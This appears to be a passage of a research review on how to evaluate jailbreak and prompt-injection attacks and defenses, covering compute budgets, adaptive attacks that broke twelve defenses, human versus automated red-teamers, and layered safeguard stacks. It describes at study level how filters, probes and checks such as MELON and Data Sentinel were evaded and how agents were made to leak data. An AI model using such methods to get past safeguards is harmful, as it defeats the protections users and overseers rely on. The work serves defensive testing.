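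*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead adds up the computation of the attacker, target and judge. Processing $L$ tokens with a model that has $P$ parameters takes roughly

$$C \approx 2PL$$

arithmetic operations. A 500-token exchange takes about 7 trillion operations with a 7-billion-parameter model and 70 trillion with a 70-billion-parameter one, although each counts as one query. This puts GCG's gradient steps and PAIR's drafts on the same scale. A tester usually can't calculate it for a closed model, because the company doesn't publish the model's size.

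Neither measure automatically includes the work of preparing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero computation, however long it took to find them. The work behind AmpleGCG's training data, MAJIC's table and hand-written templates would also go uncounted. A fair comparison would list this work separately, along with the number of behaviors it covers.

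*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a testing toolkit, tracks queries, running time and computation separately, and splits each between developing an attack and sampling replies. That seems better than choosing one number, because the number of queries matters to an attacker who reaches a closed model through one account but not to one who has a private copy of the target.

Trying many versions of a combined attack on the test behaviors and reporting the best one can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose 30 versions of a combination all have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester runs each on 100 behaviors. If the results were independent, the best version would typically score about 60% by luck. A single attack with fixed settings wouldn't get this advantage. The tester should tune both sides with similar effort on separate behaviors, then run each chosen version once on the test set.

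### When the helper model changes the result

Equal budgets still don't make a comparison fair if the attacks use different helper models. Hong and colleagues tested ABJAttack, which has a helper write part of the prompt, against Qwen3-8B. They changed only the helper:

| Helper model | ASR | Helper refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 12% |
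| Vicuna-13B | 61% | 0% |

The oldest and least capable helper did best, partly because it never refused to help. The 34-point range is larger than many of the gains that researchers attribute to combining attacks. If a combination uses one helper and a single attack uses another, the difference in their results may therefore come mostly from the helpers.

Counting a behavior as broken if any of the four helpers succeeded gave 88%. This large gain could come from the variety of helpers or from using four runs per behavior. Four independent runs with Vicuna would have reached 98%. Repeated runs are almost certainly not independent, so only a test with four Vicuna runs per behavior could show how much of the gain came from using different helpers.

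The information the judge receives can matter even more. Hong and colleagues had HarmBench's classifier judge the same saved ABJAttack replies twice. It flagged 3% to 18% of the replies, depending on the helper, when it received the original request as the description of the harmful behavior, and 83% to 94% when it received the full attack prompt instead.

### Does a successful attack get a capable answer?

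A jailbreak can confuse the target model as well as get past its refusals. Ministral-8B complied with 55% of the plain harmful requests that Hong and colleagues sent, but only 25% on average across 16 attacks, and in some cases it couldn't follow the rewritten request. Earlier researchers found that complex jailbreaks could make a model's answers considerably worse, and called this loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

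That finding doesn't hold equally for stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five multiple-choice benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. Expert red-teamers had developed most of the jailbreaks, and 19 used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort lost only 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones couldn't.

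Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt generally caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, so combining several techniques may cause losses that the success rate doesn't measure. However, Boundary Point Jailbreaking caused a loss of only 2% for Opus 4.6. This automated attack searches for a prefix that gets past safety classifiers, and it leaves the question itself unchanged.

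Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect substitute for harmful work, which may take many steps. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on benchmarks that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, still recommend that developers of frontier models not count on jailbreaks to make answers much worse. That advice seems right, since the loss has shrunk as models improved, and newer models have already replaced Opus 4.6.

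For weaker targets, how much of the model's ability an attack removes can change which attack is more dangerous. As a rough illustration, if we multiply success rate by retained ability, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time but removes a third of the model's ability scores 0.60, while one that succeeds 70% of the time with no loss scores 0.70.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a combined attack should report:

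- success rates at several budgets for the combination, each of its members, and the best single attack with the combination's whole budget
- which behaviors each attack broke, with margins of error for the success rates
- target queries, helper calls and computation as separate figures, with preparation costs listed separately
- how many versions the tester tried, and on which behaviors
- the helper model, the target's sampling settings, and what makes one attempt different from the next
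- the judge's temperature, the exact text it receives, and its error rates on human-checked replies from each attack and target
- how well the target performs under the same attack on harmless tasks with known answers

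## How far do tests with static or single attacks overstate robustness?

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly broke image-classifier defenses that had done well in their developers' own tests. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images in 2017. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they found that some defenses merely spoiled the gradients attackers were using, and they broke these defenses with attacks that worked around the spoiled gradients. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke another group of defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Nasr and colleagues point out that successful attacks on such defenses were often variants of simple, well-known methods.

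Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025), which makes the same case for language models. Developers usually tested their defenses with static attack sets or with attacks, such as GCG, that were not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how image classifiers were tested a decade earlier. Part of the reason is that testers of image classifiers had algorithms that needed little compute and beat any human attacker. Automated attacks on language models were slower and less reliable, and skilled people often did better.

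### Twelve defenses and one general method

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as the same loop: propose some attacks, score them, select the most promising, and update whatever produces the next ones. They used four versions of it:

- **Gradient search:** ordinary GCG, which they ran against only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacker model had five tries per session to improve an attack, with 32 sessions per case.
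- **Guided search:** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the best went into the next round, for up to 800 queries.
- **People:** participants in the online competition watched what the target did and revised their attacks, with $20,000 in prizes at stake.

Much of the adaptation came from giving the attackers information about the defenses. The reinforcement learning attacker received each paper's explanation of how its defense worked, and the search attacker received the filters' confidence scores.

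Protective prompts offered almost no protection against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while guided search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defense, RPO, adds protective text found by gradient search. An attack using reinforcement learning broke it on 98% of HarmBench requests, and GCG broke it on 96%.

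Training models to resist attacks did no better. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% with static attacks, but guided search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded every time against circuit breakers and against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, the search attack got past three filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) at least 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

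The last two defenses depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. The reinforcement learning attacker evaded this check and still made the target perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search attack beat MELON 95% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B by using instructions that applied only to the first run.

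These static results depended heavily on the model. The table shows success rates on 80 AgentDojo cases:

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
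| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack was a single template that comes with AgentDojo. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense would have had a perfect score on that model. The 1% for Spotlighting came from using it with Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted the template. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate by only two percentage points, so even a static test would have shown that the defense was weak on that model.

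PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points across the four models tested. It also made the agent much less useful, and Gemini's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%.

All 12 defenses failed, but Nasr and colleagues left out an important kind of defense, such as CaMeL, that plans an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. Planning first would have made the attacks certain to fail in most of the chosen cases, but it suits only some tasks, because an agent often needs to read something before deciding what to do.

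### Three parts of the gap

A jump from 2% to 96% could have several causes. Let $A_0$ be the success rate of a static attack, $A_1$ that of an adapted attack with a small budget, $A_2$ that of the same attack with a large budget, and $A_3$ that of several adapted attacks sharing the large budget. Then

$$A_3 - A_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1) + (A_3 - A_2)$$

If the four rates were 2%, 50%, 85% and 90%, adaptation would account for 48 percentage points of the increase, the larger budget for 35, and using several attacks for five. Someone who saw only the first and last rates might attribute all 88 points to combining attacks. Using several attacks can also lower the success rate, because splitting a budget among them leaves less for the best one.

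Nasr and colleagues mostly measured the first two parts together, because they replaced one fixed template with an adapted attack that could make hundreds of queries. They chose the attack they expected to work best on each defense and didn't test what combining attacks would add.

### How much comes from adapting the attack?

The MELON results partly separate the effect of search from the effect of knowing the defense. On Llama-3.3-70B, the static template succeeded 23% of the time. Search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense, and 95% when the attacker model had information about how MELON worked. Running a new search with many more attempts therefore added 53 points, and information about the defense added another 19.

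Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this more directly in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They used three attack methods against eight defenses. The methods were a version of TAP, a random search called Beam Search, and Actor-Critic, in which one model proposes attacks and another suggests improvements. The researchers first developed attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 and tried them on the defended versions, then used the same methods to develop new attacks with each defense in place.

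The attacker's goal was to make Gemini leak a passport number from the user's conversation. An attack had to work on conversations that the search hadn't used, so its success rate is the share of 500 new conversations from which it stole the number. The table gives the best of the three attacks in each case:

| Defense | Developed without the defense | Developed against the defense |
|---|---|---|
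| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier compares response with untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier compares response with user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

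The averages of the two columns are almost the same, at 54.8% and 55.7%. Adaptation helped against six defenses and hurt against the other two. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses gave the search a poor signal without making the model much safer, as some defenses for image classifiers had done. Taking the higher figure for each defense raises the average to 65.5%, so a tester should run both kinds of attack.

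The attacks in the first column were new and made for the same model, which isn't typical of a static test. Nasr and colleagues used a much weaker template, which search beat by 70 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro even without a defense. Much of the gap they found probably comes from the old template's weakness rather than from flaws in the particular defenses.

Reusing old attacks to test a newer model can be especially misleading. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection and tested it with attacks developed on Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. The two tests used different tools and scenarios, so the difference between 18% and 94.6% doesn't measure the effect exactly, but Google would have badly overestimated the model's robustness if it had stopped at the first test.

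### How much comes from a larger budget?

Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per case, but their search rarely needed that many. In successful cases, the first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. They think several separate searches would have found more attacks on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

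Extra queries mattered more on newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave each attack up to 320 queries, divided among 16 agents in eight teams. The agents could see one another's best attacks and leave notes for their teammates. Each team started with a suggested strategy, which it could abandon.

Kurakin and colleagues tested 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make the target use an unrelated tool. For example, an agent arranging a tutoring session might have to record someone's blood pressure. They varied both the number of queries and the model that ran the attack:

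| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

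Gemini 4 Argon would have looked completely robust if tested only with the weaker attacker. A stronger attacker with about twice as many queries broke a third of the scenarios. The last two columns isolate the effect of extra queries, while the first two show that attacker quality can matter just as much.

The 34% comes from a test in which the forced actions were harmless, so the model had fewer signs of an attack to detect, and Google had turned off the defenses outside the model. It doesn't mean that attackers could steal data from a third of Gemini's users. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test whether models follow instructions from untrusted text, rather than whether they recognize harm.

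An attacker's success also depends on how it uses its queries. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI compared two attackers with the same number of queries. One made independent attempts, while the other saw the result of each attempt before making the next. The second succeeded more often, and its advantage generally grew with the number of queries. Some of the benefit of more queries therefore depends on being able to learn from failures.

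A public competition on prompt injection shows how much apparent robustness can depend on the measure used. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from AI developers and government institutes. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final response.

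Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, at 0.5%, but participants made roughly 12,000 attempts on it and broke 13 of its 37 behaviors, or 35%. A developer could truthfully report either figure from the same competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate per attempt, at 8.5%, and participants broke all 37 of its behaviors.

If 12,000 attempts had been spread evenly across the behaviors, each with the same independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have elicited about 80% of the behaviors. Some behaviors were therefore probably much harder to elicit than others, although participants also divided their attempts unevenly.

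Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts on every model. Because participants could reuse a successful idea, they did not necessarily elicit new behaviors at the same rate. With only small changes, one template worked on 21 of the competition's 41 behaviors and on nine models.

### How much comes from using several attacks?

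A single adapted attack can also give a misleading result. When Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 with shared calendar events, Beam Search never stole a passport number, while TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time. A team relying only on Beam Search would have concluded that the defense worked.

The same experiments give a rough idea of how much it helps to run several attacks. Across the eight defenses for Gemini 2.0, the three adapted attacks had an average success rate of 41.3%. TAP, the strongest of the three on average, reached 48.6%, while the best attack for each defense averaged 55.7%. Running all three would therefore have beaten TAP alone by at least seven points. The gain could be larger, since different attacks may work on different conversations.

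However, Shi and colleagues didn't give TAP the three attacks' combined budget, which was far larger than its own.

RPO is the only defense for which Nasr and colleagues report success rates for two automated attacks, reinforcement learning and GCG. Reinforcement learning alone succeeded on 98% of requests, so adding GCG could have raised the total by at most two percentage points.

Combining weak attacks may not help much either. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) tested four attacks on Llama-2-7B. Prompts written by people succeeded 1.5% of the time, GCG 9%, AutoDAN 0% and TAP 3%. At these rates, all four run on the same requests could together break at most 13.5% of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already reached 100% on that model in 2024 with one well-adapted joint attack. The two studies used different requests and judges,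 but the gap is so large that the number of attacks was probably not the main problem.

Kurakin and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a combination, though they tested a warm start rather than several attack methods. Their agents started with no stored strategies and had at most 150 queries per scenario to attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, they broke 65% of scenarios, and 95% when each success could add a strategy for later scenarios to use. With the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, the rate rose from 9% to 39%.

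This comparison needed no extra queries to the target, so it clearly helped to share what worked. It doesn't show what would happen if the agents also used GCG or another method. Using eight teams may also have strengthened the attack, but Kurakin and colleagues didn't compare this design with a single team using all 320 queries.

None of these studies isolates the third part of the gap, because none compares several adapted attacks with the best single one at an equal budget. The existing evidence shows that relying on one attack can be a serious mistake if it is the wrong one. How much a combination adds to a well-chosen attack is still unclear.

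### People and automated attackers

In 2025, people still seemed to be the strongest attackers. The participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition together had a success rate of 100%, compared with 69% for guided search, on the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense.

The gap between the search and individual participants was much smaller. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two cases more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once per case, which put it at a disadvantage because its results varied considerably between runs.

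Average success rates for human attackers are also hard to interpret. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place. Participants didn't know which challenges had defenses. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Different people may have taken part, and they may have reused ideas that had worked elsewhere.

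By mid-2026, automated attackers had overtaken people on at least some tests. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by having it attack a varied group of models that were learning to resist it, then tested it on scenarios from the first round of Gray Swan's competition. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human participants when it could write only one attack, and did better when it could test its attacks on the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either the people or GPT-5.5.

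Human attacks have also become less useful for telling new models apart. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These are old attacks sent to new models, so the low rate could reflect the same problem Google had with Gemini 2.5. Gemini 4 Argon's 34% came from a different set of tasks, but it shows why a developer shouldn't treat a rate below 1% as conclusive evidence of robustness.

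Developers have responded by repeating the tests. Gray Swan had held six rounds of its competition by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The report also includes a test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which Anthropic had used to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5. Repeating the competition with new scenarios reduces the chance that a model does well only because its developer trained it on old attacks.

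Outside testers have fewer options because developers rarely release their strongest automated attackers, partly to keep them from criminals. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attack, Prompt Siren, that they could reproduce from public code. It succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer defenses turned on. Their own attacker succeeded in 6, with only 25 queries per case. Someone with only the public tool could easily have overestimated the system's safety.

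### Do real attackers have this much time and access?

Many of these tests give the attacker advantages that a criminal might not have. In Gray Swan's competition, participants could read the conversation before writing an attack, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues also asked developers to turn off their filters. They describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, rather than an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. Most criminals lack the skill to design a new attack, and a company may block their accounts before they finish.

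Nasr and colleagues reply that they test whether a defense can be broken, not how many resources that takes. They follow the long-standing computer security principle that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defense can legitimately rely on an attack requiring too much computation, as encryption does. But they argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can break it by running a group of graphics processors for a day.

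This is a good reason to use strong attackers in research, but a company deciding whether to release a product also needs to know how much an attack costs. Attacks on the older models cost little. Shi and colleagues created highly successful attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10 each. These attacks also worked on conversations the attacker had never seen, so someone could develop one on their own account and then send it to many victims.

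Skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. Once one person finds a template that works on 21 behaviors, others can copy it without understanding why it works. AI agents can also do some of the harder work, as *Claudini* found for suffix attacks.

The best way to address the objection is to report how success changes with the attacker's resources, as Kurakin and colleagues do for the number of queries and the strength of the attacking model. Some defenses mainly make attacks slower. When search succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries to the first success from 13 to 46. That delay could matter if the provider suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests, but it would matter much less if the attacker could practice on a private copy of the same model and filter.

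## Do layered defenses hold against an attacker who targets the whole stack?

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses, mostly one at a time, but developers often run several safeguards together. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are adopting this strategy, called defense-in-depth, to limit the damage when one safeguard fails.

If two safeguards each let 20% of attacks through and fail independently, only 4% of attacks get past both. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) advises stacking guardrails in the hope that their mistakes will be uncorrelated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the opposite extreme, where every protection fails under the same conditions and having several is no better than having one.

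Most stacks probably fall somewhere in between. If the two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is exactly

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation. With both rates at 20% and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. That is more than three times the 4% estimate for independent safeguards.

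### Three ways to test safeguards together

The formula is only useful to a tester who knows the correlation. An obvious way to measure it is to attack each safeguard separately and check whether the same behaviors break. But an adaptive attacker uses a different prompt against each safeguard, and in a real stack one prompt has to get past them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, therefore separate three quantities:

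| Quantity | Prompts used | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior overlap | A different prompt for each safeguard | Whether an attacker can obtain the same behaviors past each one |
| Prompt overlap | The same prompt for both safeguards | Whether both miss the same input |
| Stack success rate | Prompts developed against the whole stack | How often an attacker beats the complete system |

Suppose a stack has a perplexity filter and a guard model. An attacker gets a behavior past the filter with fluent prose and gets the same behavior past the guard with a gibberish suffix, so the behavior overlap is complete. But if the guard blocks the prose and the filter blocks the suffix, the prompt overlap is zero. A tester can't tell from either kind of overlap whether an attacker who targets both safeguards will find another prompt that passes both.

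The formula describes prompt overlap, and it applies only when both safeguards judge the same input. Some safeguards rewrite the prompt or add text to it, so the rest of the stack receives a different input.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on a stack of seven safeguards:

- a likelihood filter, which is a perplexity filter applied to short stretches of text
- a filter for unusual tokens
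- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two probes, simple classifiers that use the target's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- an aggregator that sends several altered copies of the prompt and returns a reply from the majority, whether that is to refuse or to comply

The experiments used 100 behaviors from JailbreakBench and two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. One attack, a genetic search modeled on AutoDAN, recombined sentences from a fixed pool. The other, like PAIR, used an attacker model to rewrite its prompts. Both attacks factored in the safeguard they faced, and each ran three times with different random seeds.

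### Correlation without any safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the genetic attack three times against Vicuna without safeguards. The results had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62, which safeguards could not have caused.

Differences in difficulty between behaviors can produce a correlation this high. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on half of the behaviors and 10% of the time on the rest. Each run breaks 50% of behaviors on average, and two runs both break 41% of them on average, instead of the 25% we would expect if their results were unrelated. That gives a correlation of 0.64, although luck in one run has no effect on the other.

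Given this control, the correlations for the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses. These behavior-level correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the control, which itself varied from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on the pair of runs. Adjusting for the difficulty of each behavior removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards may still share some weaknesses, but this test can't detect them.

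The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it failed on different behaviors. Two safeguards can't both fail more often than the better one does, so when their failure rates differ, the correlation can't reach 1. If $p_1$ is the smaller rate, the maximum is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

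The genetic attack got past the guard 3% of the time and past the likelihood filter 72% of the time. At those rates, the correlation between getting past the guard and getting past the filter can be at most 0.11, which is what was measured. The attack must therefore have gotten past the filter on nearly every behavior where it got past the guard.

### A safeguard's strength depends on the attack

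These are the shares of prompts that five of the safeguards blocked on Vicuna. The other two don't block prompts directly.

| Safeguard | Plain requests | Requests with one fixed suffix | Prompts from the genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Unusual-token filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |

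The likelihood filter would have looked perfect to a tester who used only the fixed suffix, and useless to one who used only fluent prompts. The guard looked strong in every column, so it would have been the natural safeguard to keep if the tests had stopped there.

The attack that rewrote its own prompts gave a different picture. The last column below counts a behavior as broken in a given run if either attack succeeded, and comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed's counts for each safeguard:

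| Safeguard on Vicuna | Genetic search | Rewriting attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 75% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The rewriting attack succeeded against the guard six times as often as the genetic search, with about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts (a median of 24 per behavior, compared with 720). Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard flagged the genetic search's recombined sentences as a jailbreak, while the attacker model found wording that seemed harmless.

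The guard stopped 81% of the rewriting attacks, but 78% of those attacks failed even with no safeguard, so the guard contributed very little. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, because the searches against safeguards could start from prompts that had already worked on the undefended model.

This is some of the clearest evidence for testing with more than one attack. Adding the rewriting attack to the genetic search raised the total by only two percentage points without a safeguard, but by 18 points with one. From the first result alone, a tester might reasonably have dropped the rewriting attack as redundant.

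### When safeguards fail by doing nothing

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one run of the genetic search against each safeguard and against the undefended model, then sent every prompt to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both passed on Vicuna's own replies. This gave the two safeguards a correlation of exactly 1, which doesn't show that they share every weakness. The unusual-token filter blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard 786.

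A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend sending the same prompts to the undefended model, which exposes both problems.

### Attacking the complete stack

Finally, they ran the genetic search directly against assembled stacks on Vicuna. The estimate in this table is the share of behaviors that broke in the separate tests of every safeguard in the stack:

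| Stack | Best safeguard alone | Estimate from separate tests | Measured on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Likelihood and unusual-token filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |

The full stack let through 2.3% of attacks and the guard alone 3.0%, a difference too small to mean much. Alotaibi and Ahmed report no test of the full stack against the rewriting attack, which got past the guard more often. The stack's low figure could therefore be as specific to the genetic search as the guard's 3.0% was.

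Without the guard, the other six safeguards together did only about seven points better than the best of them alone, while the separate tests had suggested a gain of 17. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member. For all five stacks, estimates from the separate tests overstated the protection by 7 to 10 points.

They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but much of it probably comes from luck in the attack. The two filters in the last row blocked none of the genetic search's prompts when tested separately, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet the estimate was still seven points too low. The formula produces nearly the same gap with no safeguards. If two runs each break 74% of behaviors and have a correlation of 0.62, it implies that both break a given behavior 67% of the time. Requiring success in several runs makes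 the stack look safer because each added run gives the attack another chance to fail.

The results on harmless requests are better evidence of interactions between safeguards, because they involved no search. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused a combined 60 of 100 harmless requests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or how the target replies to it, and together they evidently caused refusals that neither caused alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a second set, which resemble harmful ones.

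A safeguard that makes different mistakes from the rest helps stop attacks, but it can also lead to more refusals of ordinary users' harmless requests. If two safeguards each refuse 5% of harmless requests, together they refuse 9.75% if their mistakes are independent but only 5% if they refuse the same ones.

On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks. It also refused every harmless request in both sets, so its perfect score has little practical value. Llama-2 had already refused half of the first set without any safeguards. The estimate for six safeguards was again too low, at 1.3% against a measured 6.3%.

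Both target models are small and date from 2023, and the study covers only single-turn jailbreaks. The grading was also noisy. The automatic grader's verdict changed 4.7% of the time when it scored the same reply twice, and a second grader gave a different verdict on 13% to 23% of Vicuna's replies. Errors this large can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could affect comparisons between safeguards that differ by only a few points. The correlations are also uninformative when a safeguard blocks almost everything, so this method works worst on the strongest defenses.

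### CASCADE

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, looked for good combinations of safeguards rather than measuring how their failures overlap. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defenses, and kept five attacks that worked well on undefended models. They then chose the best safeguards for each stage (input guards that screen the prompt, text added to the prompt, and output guards that screen the reply) and combined safeguards across stages.

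They recommend three combinations, depending on whether a developer cares most about security, answer quality or memory. These results are averages, with the attacks tested on Vicuna and GPT-3.5:

| Combination | Cut in ASR | Change in answer quality | Parameters added | Delay added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |
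| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Two smaller input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

Another combination cut the attack success rate by 98.2%, but it lowered answer quality by 14.3%. The recommended combinations also worked on newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, the first of them stopped every attack on 200 HarmBench behaviors, but it also rejected 7.6% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious.

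An average over five attacks can hide a serious weakness, because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works. The results on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite illustrate this:

| Combination | Average cut in ASR | ASR of the most successful attack | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a reminder and three output guards | 96.3% | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 96.1% | 13.0% | 7.2% |
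| Two smaller input guards | 84.8% | 57.0% | 1.2% |

The smallest combination cut ASR by 85% on average, yet ReNeLLM still broke 57% of behaviors.

Luo and Han don't report correlations, but their figures for Vicuna allow a rough check. The table compares two input guards and two output guards with all four together. The SequentialBreak attack uses fixed templates.

| Attack | Past the input guards | Past the output guards | Estimate if independent | Past all four |
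|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 48% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| SequentialBreak | 19% | 56% | 11% | 20% |

The input and output guards failed almost independently against ReNeLLM, but adding the output guards to the input guards did not help against SequentialBreak. On GPT-3.5, however, the output guards did help against SequentialBreak, lowering its success rate from 21% to 16%. These estimates are only approximate because each behavior received dozens of attempts, but they suggest that the correlation between two safeguards' failures depends on the attack and the model, so developers can't reuse a single figure.

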